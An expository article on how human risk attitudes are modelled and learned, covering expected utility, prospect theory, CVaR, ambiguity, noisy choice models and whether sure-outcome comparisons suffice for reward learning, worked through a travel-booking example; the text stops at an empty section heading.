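# Learning human risk attitudes from lottery comparisons and demonstrations

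## What a risk attitude is and how it is modelled

A risk attitude is a person's readiness to accept or avoid options whose outcome depends on chance. Two people can agree about which outcomes are good and how likely each one is, and still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Economists have long studied such disagreements to explain why people buy insurance, hold bonds or visit casinos. Risk attitudes now also matter for software that acts on someone's behalf, such as a program that invests savings or drives a car. Such a program constantly chooses among uncertain options, and knowing which outcomes its user prefers is not enough to decide how much risk to take. Researchers try to learn risk attitudes from people's choices between gambles and from records of what people do in uncertain surroundings. Both approaches need a mathematical model of the attitude, with parameters that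 can be estimated from the data.

### What a lottery is worth for sure

In the technical sense, a lottery is any option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities, such as an operation with a known success rate.

A lottery that pays 100 dollars or nothing with equal probability has an expected value of 50 dollars, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected value alone is risk neutral and would be equally happy with 50 dollars for sure. Many people would settle for less. The sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery is its certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or how much expected value the person would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

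Suppose a person's choices follow the square root of money. The utility of 100 is then 10, the utility of nothing is 0, and the average is 5. The sure amount with a utility of 5 is 25. So the certainty equivalent is 25 and the risk premium is also 25. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, give the general formulas for a lottery X and a utility function u:

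certainty equivalent = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

risk premium = E[X] − certainty equivalent

The premium arises because the curve flattens as the amount grows. Going from 0 to 50 adds about 7.1 to the square root, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 2.9, so the possible gain above 50 counts for less than the possible shortfall below it. Any curve that flattens like this (a concave curve) puts the certainty equivalent below the expected value, which is risk aversion. A curve that steepens produces risk seeking.

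For small gambles, the premium is roughly half the variance of the lottery multiplied by −u″/u′, a measure of curvature called the Arrow–Pratt coefficient after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Under square-root utility, this approximation gives 0.125 for an even chance of 45 or 55, which is almost exactly right. For an even chance of 100 or nothing, it gives 12.5, half the true premium. The coefficient describes an attitude near one level of wealth, so it is a poor guide to large gambles.

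### The expected utility theorem

Nothing so far explains why anyone should rank lotteries by their average utility. The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets it out as a list of conditions on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
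- Continuity: if she ranks three lotteries strictly from worst to best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p.

A fifth condition, which Stefánsson notes that people often forget, is that she cares only about the final probabilities, however many stages of chance lie behind them. Someone whose preferences meet the conditions ranks lotteries as if she were computing, for each one,

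EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and preferring the larger number. The converse also holds: anyone who ranks lotteries by such a formula meets the conditions.

Independence means ignoring whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. It is why the formula can be a plain sum, with one term for each outcome and no terms for interactions between outcomes.

The theorem does not fix the scale or zero point of u. Replacing √x with 3 + 7√x multiplies the average utility of every lottery by 7 and then adds 3. This leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, so no choice could show which function is right. A utility of 10 therefore means nothing by itself, and one person's 10 is not comparable with another's. But a person's choices do show how differences between her utilities compare. In Stefánsson's example, a person prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit.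 If she is indifferent between a banana for sure and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of an apple and otherwise a citrus fruit, then the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from the citrus fruit's to the apple's.

To fit u to data, researchers usually pick a family of curves with one or two parameters. A common choice is power utility,

u(x) = xᵃ for x ≥ 0

where an exponent a below 1 gives risk aversion, a = 1 gives risk neutrality and a above 1 gives risk seeking. The even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 45 for sure at a = 0.88, 25 at a = 0.5 and 71 at a = 2. Power utility has the further property that multiplying all the prizes by some number multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same number, so a person who wants 25 for this lottery wants 25,000 for the same lottery over 100,000. Whether real people behave like that at high stakes is an empirical matter.

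### The Allais choices and probability weighting

In expected utility theory, risk attitudes can differ only in the shape of u. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais found choices that no shape of u can explain. In Stefánsson's version, a person first chooses between £2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of £2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure £2,400. The person then chooses between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of £2,500.

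If u(0) = 0, taking the sure amount implies that u(2,400) is greater than 33/34 times u(2,500). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 shows that 0.34 u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 u(2,500), which is the ranking the person rejects in the other choice. Independence requires the same ranking in both pairs, because each lottery in the later pair gives a 34% chance of receiving the corresponding option from the earlier pair and otherwise pays nothing.

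One can reconcile these choices with the theory by redescribing the outcomes, so that getting nothing when £2,400 was available for certain counts as "nothing plus disappointment". Others treat the choices as mistakes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made them himself, then persuaded himself that they were wrong. Still, the pattern is common enough that a descriptive model has to account for it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a related pair of problems whose payoffs depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53% violated independence in the way Allais described.

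Probability weighting explains this by letting people treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Tversky and Kahneman's version is cumulative prospect theory. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, such as the person's current wealth, and evaluates them with

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

where λ above 1 expresses loss aversion, the tendency of losses to weigh more than equal gains. A weighting function then bends the probabilities:

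w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a separate parameter δ in place of γ for losses. The function applies to cumulative probabilities. The weight on a gain is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. For a lottery that pays 100, 50 or nothing with a third each, the weight on 100 is w(1/3) and the weight on 50 is w(2/3) − w(1/3). The 1979 version of the theory bent each probability separately, and could end up ranking a lottery above another that was plainly better.

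Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between lotteries and lists of sure amounts. The median estimates were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these values, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13, an even chance 0.42, and a chance of 33/34 only 0.84. The low weight on 33/34 makes the sure £2,400 attractive. The weighting function is nearly flat between 33% and 34%, so the lottery with the larger prize has the higher value in that comparison, and the model reproduces both of Allais's choices.

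The students' answers also show why a single question cannot separate curvature from probability weighting. Their median certainty equivalent for an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing was 36 dollars, which power utility with an exponent of 0.68 and no weighting also gives. But the same students valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, well above its expected value of 5, while the same utility function predicts little more than 1.

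In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin described another difficulty with expected utility, which gives a reason to include loss aversion in the model. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 105. Her utility curve must then bend so much over larger sums that she also turns down an even chance of losing 2,000 dollars or winning any amount. Few people are like that. Loss aversion puts a kink in the curve at the reference point, which can explain why she refuses the small bet without implying that she would refuse the large one.

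### Risk measures and the worst case

Risk measures, which come from operations research and finance, do without a utility curve. The best known is conditional value at risk. For a payoff Z, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) defines it, conditional value at risk at level α is

CVaR(Z; α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(β) dβ

where q(β) is the β-quantile of Z (this α has nothing to do with the exponent in prospect theory). In words, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary expected value, and as α shrinks only the very worst outcomes count. For 100 or nothing at α = 2/3, the worst two thirds of the probability consist of the whole half that pays nothing and a further sixth that pays 100, and the average over that portion is 25.

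We can get the same number by imagining an opponent who may change the probabilities but may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the restriction in this form. At α = 2/3 the factor is 1.5, so the opponent can raise the chance of winning nothing from 0.5 to 0.75, which lowers the expected value to 25. The set of distributions the opponent can choose from is called the risk envelope.

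Conditional value at risk belongs to a wider class, the coherent risk measures. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, state the four defining conditions for costs, where a larger number is worse:

- A cost that is never higher than another is no riskier.
- Adding a fixed amount to the cost adds that amount to the risk.
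- Multiplying the cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by it.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so spreading one's bets never hurts.

Artzner and colleagues proved in 1999 that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst expected cost an opponent can cause by choosing a distribution from some closed, convex set, called the envelope. A person is risk neutral if the envelope contains only the stated probabilities, and prepares for the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution.

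Square-root utility and conditional value at risk at 2/3 both value an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25, which is a risk premium of 25 below the mean. If both outcomes increase by 100, conditional value at risk gives 125, and the premium is still 25. Square-root utility gives about 146, and the premium shrinks to about 4 because the utility curve is straighter at higher amounts.

*Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) reserves expected utility and prospect theory for modelling how people value prospects, and a risk measure, conditional value at risk, for engineering problems that require a guarantee against large losses. Singh and colleagues instead fit coherent risk measures to people, partly because the worst-case form makes the computation tractable and partly because an envelope can also represent a person who is unsure of the probabilities.

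### Ellsberg's urns: risk and ambiguity

All the lotteries above came with stated probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked how people choose when some probabilities are unknown. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Most people offered 100 dollars for drawing a red ball choose the urn with the known mixture, and most choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball.

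If her bets reflect her beliefs, her choice for red implies that she thinks the unknown urn is less than half red, and her choice for black implies that she thinks it is less than half black. No probabilities satisfy both. Changing the utility function can't explain the choices either, because every bet involves the same two prizes. Ellsberg concluded that people respond not only to the desirability of the prizes and the likelihood of the events, but also to the quality of their information about the likelihoods, including how much they have, how reliable it is and how far the sources agree. He called a lack of good information ambiguity. Risk, by contrast, is uncertainty with known probabilities.

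Savage was among the people who kept to their choices after hearing the objection, even though those choices violated his own axioms. A minority instead preferred the unknown urn both times, so aversion to ambiguity varies among people, as aversion to risk does.

A common explanation of the majority's choices is that people judge each bet by its lowest expected value across all the probabilities they consider possible. A bet on the known urn has an expected value of 50 dollars. A bet on the unknown urn could have any expected value from 0 to 100 dollars, so its worst case is 0. Taking the worst case over a risk envelope is the same calculation, so Singh and colleagues can cover both risk and ambiguity with one model. However, we cannot tell from a fitted envelope whether the person dislikes risk or distrusts the odds.

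### Noisy answers

People do not always answer the same question the same way. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six lotteries in later sessions, the correlation between the students' earlier and later certainty equivalents averaged only 0.55. Any method that learns from choices has to allow for this noise.

The usual device for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who proposed it in 1952. Each option has a score, and the larger the gap between the scores, the more reliably people pick the better option:

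P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(score of A − score of B)))

Here β sets how consistent the person is. With β = 1, the person chooses A 50% of the time when the gap is zero, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. For lotteries, the score can be expected utility. A person with square-root utility who compares 30 for sure (utility 5.48) with 100 or nothing (utility 5) takes the sure amount 62% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 5. Adding a constant to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so the scale of utility and β cannot be separated from comparisons alone.

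For more than two options, the same idea makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to exp(β × score). In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) call this rule the Boltzmann model and apply it to the actions a person could take at a given moment.

### Behaviour over time

People reveal much of their attitude to risk through long sequences of actions. The standard model for these sequences is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that predicting the next state requires knowing only the current state and action.

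In Singh and colleagues' driving experiment, for example, ten people sat in a simulator and followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The state includes the positions and speeds of both cars, the actions are steering and using the pedals, and the randomness comes from what the car in front does next. The reward could be higher for a short gap and very low for a collision. Singh and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

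A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (again a different quantity from the γ of prospect theory) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Since chance affects the states, the return is random, and choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over returns. The textbook objective is to maximise the expected return, which is risk-neutral. A cautious person might instead maximise the average of a concave function of the return, or the return's conditional value at risk.

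The choice of objective affects what a reward number means. Grand-Clément points out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged when the objective is expected return. With a curved utility function, adding a constant can change which choice is best. The person with square-root utility prefers a sure 30 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If 100 is added to every outcome, she prefers the gamble, an even chance of 200 or 100, to a sure 130.

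A demonstration is a record of the states a person met and the actions she took. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. A typical method uses an exponential rule like the one above to calculate how probable each recorded action would be under a candidate reward, then searches for the reward that makes the whole record most probable. Singh and colleagues observe that most such methods assume the person is risk neutral. If a driver stays far back because she dislikes risk, such a method can only attribute her caution to the reward, so it will tend to overstate how bad she thinks a collision is.

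### Three explanations of a cautious choice

Suppose a person turns down the even chance of 100 or nothing and takes 30 for sure. Three different explanations fit this choice. She may be cautious about risk itself, valuing money in proportion to its amount but giving the winning half a weight of only 0.25 because she dislikes leaving things to chance. She may have no feeling about risk either way but value 100 only twice as much as 25, so that the average value of the two outcomes equals the value of 25 for sure. Or she may value money in proportion to its amount and not mind risk, but suspect that the coin is loaded and that her real chance of winning is one in four. In all three cases, she values the lottery at 25 and takes the 30.

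Expected utility theory uses a single function, u, to represent both a person's attitude to risk and the value she places on outcomes. Critics find this unsatisfactory. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that each extra pound is worth the same to them, yet one accepts an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses it. Many economists have replied that they only need a formula that predicts choices. That reply is adequate for predicting more choices of the same kind, but much less so for a system that must also choose among sure outcomes. Those choices depend only on strength of preference, which is how much better one outcome is than another, leaving risk aside. Ellsberg had already remarked that bets reveal a person's expectations and her preferences for outcomes at the same time, and that someone has to separate the two.

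The same problem arises with a driver who keeps a long gap from the car in front. She may dislike risk, dread a collision more than most people do, or think the other car is likely to brake. A single stretch of driving is consistent with all three explanations, so to separate them researchers need to observe her when different outcomes are at stake, in different environments, or when she knows the odds.

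## Deciding whether comparisons of sure outcomes are enough

The easiest way to learn what someone wants is to show her two sure outcomes and ask which is better. Most preference datasets, the collections of human judgments that developers use to train reward models, contain only these comparisons. Lottery questions take more effort to ask and answer, so before collecting them it is worth working out what comparisons of sure outcomes can't reveal.

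Suppose a program books travel for someone. Outcome A is a direct flight tonight, B is a flight tonight with one change, and C is a flight tomorrow morning. When asked many times, she picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this gives a gap of 1 between A and B and a gap of 2 between B and C. If we rescale so that C is 0 and A is 1, B is at 0.67. We call this the comparison scale.

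The program then asks her about standby tickets, which give her A if a seat comes free and C if not. She finds a ticket with an 85% chance of a seat exactly as good as getting B for sure. Expected utility theory therefore gives B a utility of 0.85. We call the scale built from these answers the lottery scale.

A standby ticket with a 75% chance of a seat then becomes available. A program that maximises the comparison scale ranks the outcomes exactly as she does, but it assigns 0.75 to the ticket and 0.67 to B, so it buys the ticket. She would have refused it, because she wants at least an 85% chance of a seat.

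### What an order leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. Such changes can't be detected from any amount of that data. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is used for. If a change doesn't affect the best policy, someone who only wants that policy can ignore it.

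In noiseless comparisons, the person always picks the trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) with the higher return. Doubling every reward changes none of her answers, so the comparisons cannot determine the scale of the rewards. In the worst environments, they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Other environments reveal more because a return is a sum. For example, a choice between two middling steps and a good step followed by a bad one gives information about the rewards' relative sizes, provided that rewards really do add up over time.

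A single choice among three flights involves no sums. If the traveller answered without noise, the program would learn only that A beats B and B beats C, so B's value could be anywhere between the other two. The program could not determine whether a 75% standby ticket was a good choice. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. They single out noiseless comparisons as an exception, because knowing only the order of the outcomes is not enough when the environment is random.

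The same problem arises in research on language models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers could agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical comparison data but want different models, so no training method that uses only this data can satisfy both. Although the example involves no gamble, averaging over prompts is mathematically the same as averaging over chance events, and Whitfill and Slocum use this equivalence in their proofs.

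*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, a trained model can fall short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills it can choose among. In the paper's simplest example, the training method passes over a strategy that is never the best on any single query but has the highest total. Safe options are often like this. For example, flight B may be the right one to book even though it never gives the best possible outcome.

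### Sizes that come from noise

Real answers are noisy, and under the Boltzmann model noisy answers reveal more than noiseless ones, because how often a person prefers one option to another shows the size of the gap in value between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments would determine the reward of every possible step exactly. But this works only because the model specifies exactly how errors become rarer as the gap grows, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not help in this way.

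The value we infer for B from the traveller's answers depends on the choice rule we assume. Suppose she isn't concentrating on a fifth of the questions and picks at random, and follows the logistic rule on the rest. The same choice rates of 73% and 88% then give B a value of 0.74 instead of 0.67. We could detect the lapses by asking her to compare A with C directly, because the plain logistic model predicts that she will choose A 95% of the time, and the version with lapses predicts 89%.

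Attention that varies between questions is harder to detect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when attention is unknown, choices reveal only the product of attention and the reward gap. If the traveller gave the B–C questions a third of the attention she gave the A–B questions, B would be at 0.86, and the comparison scale would match the lottery scale. Comparing A with C would not help, since her attention to that question is also unknown. The same paper reports that how sharply choices respond to the reward gap varies sixfold across evaluators.

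Pooling answers from many people makes it harder to infer how strongly they prefer one option. If 73% of travellers always choose the direct flight and the rest never do, the 73% measures disagreement between travellers, not how much better any of them thinks the direct flight is. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The standard fit favours the majority's option however strongly the minority feels, even when the other option has a clearly higher average utility. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets typically contain only one answer for each pair, which is too few to estimate a choice frequency.

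For decisions about risk, the worst problem may be that choice frequencies saturate. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. In both cases, people would choose the corrected version nearly every time. In the travel example, let D be missing the trip altogether. She picks D over C by mistake about once in 1,100 questions if D is 7 units below C, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10 units below. Nobody will ask enough questions to tell these two rates apart, yet the difference could decide whether a small chance of D is acceptable. Comparisons are therefore least accurate for very bad outcomes, which matter most to a cautious person.

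### What lottery comparisons fix

Lottery comparisons reveal the relative sizes of differences in return, even when the person's choices contain no noise. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who ranks probability distributions over trajectories by their expected return. Her ranking determines the reward for every step that can happen, up to a positive scaling and a limited form of potential shaping.

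Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a bonus on arrival at a state and subtracts it on departure. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at a halfway point and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the halfway point adds 9. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is unchanged. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state. In the limited form, Φ has the same value k at every possible starting state, so every return falls by k and no comparison changes. This shift and the scaling correspond to the choice of zero point and unit, which the expected utility theorem always leaves open.

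Ranking lotteries by expected return assumes that utility is linear in the return. This doesn't limit the flight example, because rewards of 1, 0.85 and 0 reproduce the traveller's choices, with the reward for B already reflecting her attitude to risk. The assumption is more restrictive over many steps. A curved function of the total return generally can't be written as a sum of separate rewards for each step, so there may be no step-by-step reward that reproduces a person's choices.

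Skalse and colleagues also ask when it helps to combine two kinds of data. If each kind can reveal some change in the reward that the other misses, the combination leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than either alone. Demonstrations and noiseless comparisons can complement each other this way. If the traveller's actions follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, watching her accept and refuse standby tickets reveals the size of the average reward of going standby, but not how that average divides between getting a seat and missing out. Noiseless comparisons show that getting a seat is better, but not by how much.

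Noiseless comparisons of sure outcomes add nothing to complete lottery data, because a sure outcome is a lottery with one possible result. In practice nobody has complete lottery data, and collecting both kinds helps because comparisons can cover thousands of outcomes with little effort. Skalse and colleagues add that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays fixed, and that data from several environments may do more to reduce them.

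Their result on combining data assumes that one reward function produced all the data. The traveller's two scales give different values for B. If the noise model caused the difference, a better one would make them agree. But her comparisons may measure one quantity and her lottery choices another. A model fitted to all her answers at once would then put B somewhere between 0.67 and 0.85, which would be wrong for both quantities.

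### Strength of preference against utility under risk

Economists and decision theorists have argued for decades about whether these are two quantities or one. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) describes someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. By the usual definition she is risk averse. But suppose her first three oranges matter as much to her as the next five. Then three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, so risk itself doesn't bother her.

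Dyer and Sarin represent strength of preference with a value function v, for which v(w) − v(x) is larger than v(y) − v(z) exactly when she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. They then compare v with the utility function u that describes her choices between lotteries. She is relatively risk averse where u bends more than v:

−u″/u′ > −v″/v′

Equivalently, u is a concave function of v. A person can be both risk averse in the usual sense and relatively risk seeking if extra oranges lose value for her faster than her utility curve flattens.

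If the comparison scale really does measure the traveller's strength of preference, she is relatively risk averse, since B has a value of 0.67 and a utility of 0.85. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant. For someone relatively risk averse, with v running from 0 to 1, that gives

u = (1 − e^(−kv)) / (1 − e^(−k))

and a k of about 2 fits the traveller. If they are right, that one lottery answer converts the whole comparison scale. An outcome halfway between C and A in strength, for example, would be worth a 73% chance of A.

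Dyer and Sarin suggest a similar shortcut for choosing a car. A buyer may be able to answer lottery questions about cost but not about appearance, so the analyst measures her relative risk attitude on cost and applies it to appearance. The shortcut works only if her relative risk attitude is the same for all kinds of outcomes, which Dyer and Sarin offer as a conjecture to test.

John Harsanyi, by contrast, held that a person's preferences among lotteries should depend only on how strongly she feels about the outcomes. On that view, u and v are the same function, and any difference between them comes from an error in the measurement or in her choices. Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk, so v can satisfy them without matching u.

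Sarin's *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982) identifies assumptions under which comparisons of sure outcomes are enough to determine risk attitudes. The key assumption is that if an event happens, how much a person prefers one outcome to another does not depend on what she would have got had it not happened. For a traveller flying standby, the advantage of a direct flight over a connection must be the same whether missing the seat would have meant a short wait or a ruined weekend. Some people will accept this assumption and others won't, and neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's require it.

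The evidence is mixed on whether risk attitude is distinct from strength of preference. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997) measured both in 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years, and found them to be distinct. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, found that much of the apparent difference can come from assuming expected utility. They asked 47 French students to name sums of money that felt like equal steps up, which gives a value function without involving risk. They also derived utility from the students' choices between lotteries, using a method that cancels out probability weighting. The two curves did not differ significantly.

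The curve was clearly different when the researchers instead assumed expected utility and estimated it from the students' certainty equivalents for lotteries with a two-thirds chance of the better prize. Giving the two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51, a typical figure from earlier experiments, removed the difference. The stakes were hypothetical and ran to several thousand dollars, and the correction used the same weighting function for everyone. Finding no difference in the averages of a small group is also weaker evidence than showing that the two functions match in each person.

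Still, the explanation fits the traveller well. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter for gains, an 85% chance has a weight of 0.65, almost exactly B's position on the comparison scale. She may have a single scale for outcomes, with B two thirds of the way up, and give an 85% chance a weight below 0.85.

One more question could distinguish probability weighting from relative risk aversion. We could ask her what chance of A, otherwise C, would be just as good as a 50% chance of B, otherwise C. If she maximises expected utility and B has a utility of 0.85, she will answer about 43%. If she weights probabilities, she will answer about 23%. No comparison of sure outcomes could distinguish the two explanations, because both imply the same order and strengths of preference among the three flights.

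### Other ways to measure sizes

Two recent proposals try to measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another without using lotteries. In one, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one chatbot response with a better one. They then fit a reward function so that the difference in reward between the two responses matches the amount named. Their labellers reported that naming an amount made each item take only roughly 6–10% longer.

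The amounts carry information that choices miss. A model trained on amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the same people's choices. In a test where labellers said directly which of two models they preferred overall, training on amounts identified the preferred model in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

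The method assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same whatever else the person has. Because this assumption is applied to the utility function that ranks lotteries, it also makes the person risk neutral about money. That is harmless when pricing a better paragraph but not when pricing a house or a pension. Dyer and Sarin had already objected that willingness to pay measures strength of preference only if the strength of a difference in outcomes does not depend on how much money the person has, and the strength of a difference in money does not depend on the outcome. The labellers also only named amounts and never paid them.

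If the traveller would pay 40 dollars to move from B to A and 80 dollars to move from C to B, then B is again at 0.67. This is an improvement because the amounts no longer depend on a noise model, but the program still buys the 75% standby ticket. Whitfill and Slocum list inferring ratings from lottery choices as future work.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of preferences from signals that annotators produce anyway, such as how quickly they answer or how far they agree with one another. It ranks comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking as well as the choices. To allow for slow readers and long texts, it can limit each ranking to comparisons from the same annotator and of similar length. The method requires only that a stronger signal mean a stronger preference within each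 group, which is a much weaker assumption than a logistic noise model requires.

On a public dataset of chatbot preferences, using agreement among four annotators raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark from 52.6 to 55.6. Using response time instead lowered it to 47.2, about as low as random rankings. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were uninformative because they included time spent filling in other parts of the form. Agreement also has the weakness that Aouad and colleagues identify, since a bare majority can hide a minority with very strong feelings.

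Ranking gaps also gives less information than measuring them. If we know only that the traveller's preference for B over C is stronger than her preference for A over B, then B is above 0.5. Comparing gaps among many more outcomes would narrow the range, and a rich enough set would fix the scale completely. Kaufmann and colleagues motivate their work with a system that must choose between a safe action and one that is occasionally catastrophic, and they treat preference strength as the quantity such a system needs. This is Harsanyi's position, and it would serve a relatively risk averse user badly.

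### When lottery questions are worth their cost

Lottery questions are worth asking when a system must choose between uncertain options, plausible utilities for the middle outcomes lead to different choices, and the expected loss from choosing wrongly outweighs the effort of asking. A ranking of the outcomes is enough if the system only chooses among sure outcomes, or if one gamble is plainly better than another. For example, anyone who prefers A to C will take an 80% chance of A over a 75% chance if both gambles otherwise give C.

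The first step in applying the rule is to find the range of positions for B that the comparisons of sure outcomes allow. For the traveller, plausible changes to the noise model alone moved B from 0.67 to 0.74 or 0.86, and a moderate attitude to risk could move it further, so a reasonable range might be 0.6 to 0.9. Without asking her anything, the program can buy any standby ticket with a 95% chance of a seat and ignore any with a 50% chance. The decision depends on B's exact position only for tickets whose chance of a seat falls within that range.

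If the program uses 0.67, the truth is 0.85, and tickets are equally likely to have any chance of a seat from 0 to 100%, then about 18% of the time the program will buy a ticket she would refuse. Each mistake loses her, on average, 0.09 of the difference in value between flying direct tonight and flying tomorrow. Over a hundred bookings, the losses add up to about 1.7 times that difference. A few minutes of questions would be worthwhile for that many bookings, even though people's answers to lottery questions are also noisy, but probably not for a single booking.

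Lottery questions about very bad outcomes are likely to be the most useful ones to ask first. Comparisons of sure outcomes provide little information about how bad those outcomes are, and a single mistake can do serious harm. For the rest of the scale, a sensible plan is to keep the easily collected comparisons, use a few lottery questions to estimate how the person's utility curves relative to the values inferred from them, and check the result with a lottery question about a different kind of outcome. If the answer is far from the prediction, Dyer and Sarin's conjecture fails for this person, and the system needs to ask her separate lottery questions about each kind of outcome it will take risks with.

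## Choosing the form of the lottery questions

The program asked the traveller what chance of a seat would make a standby ticket exactly as good as flight B. It could instead have shown her a list of tickets and noted where she began to accept them, or asked her to choose between two risky tickets. If she maximised expected utility and made no mistakes, all three methods would give the same utilities. In practice, people's answers depend heavily on the form of the question.

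### Asking for a probability or a sure amount

The traveller answered a standard gamble, also known as a probability equivalent. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then offers a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery over those two. The analyst varies p, the chance of the best outcome, until the person is indifferent. The utility of the sure outcome is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p.

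In a certainty-equivalent question, the analyst holds the lottery fixed and varies the sure amount. Suppose a person finds 40 dollars for sure as good as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. If u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0, then u(40) = 0.5. The analyst can then split the intervals from 0 to 40 and from 40 to 100 in the same way. If 17 dollars is as good as an even chance of 40 or nothing, u(17) = 0.25, and if 67 dollars is as good as an even chance of 100 or 40, u(67) = 0.75.

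These questions are fairly easy to follow because one side is certain. But both calculations assume that the person weights outcomes by their stated probabilities. If she instead gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, as Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters imply, her utilities for 17, 40 and 67 dollars are about 0.18, 0.42 and 0.66. Her utility is then almost proportional to money, and nearly all the curvature the analyst found comes from probability weighting.

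### Price lists and free choices

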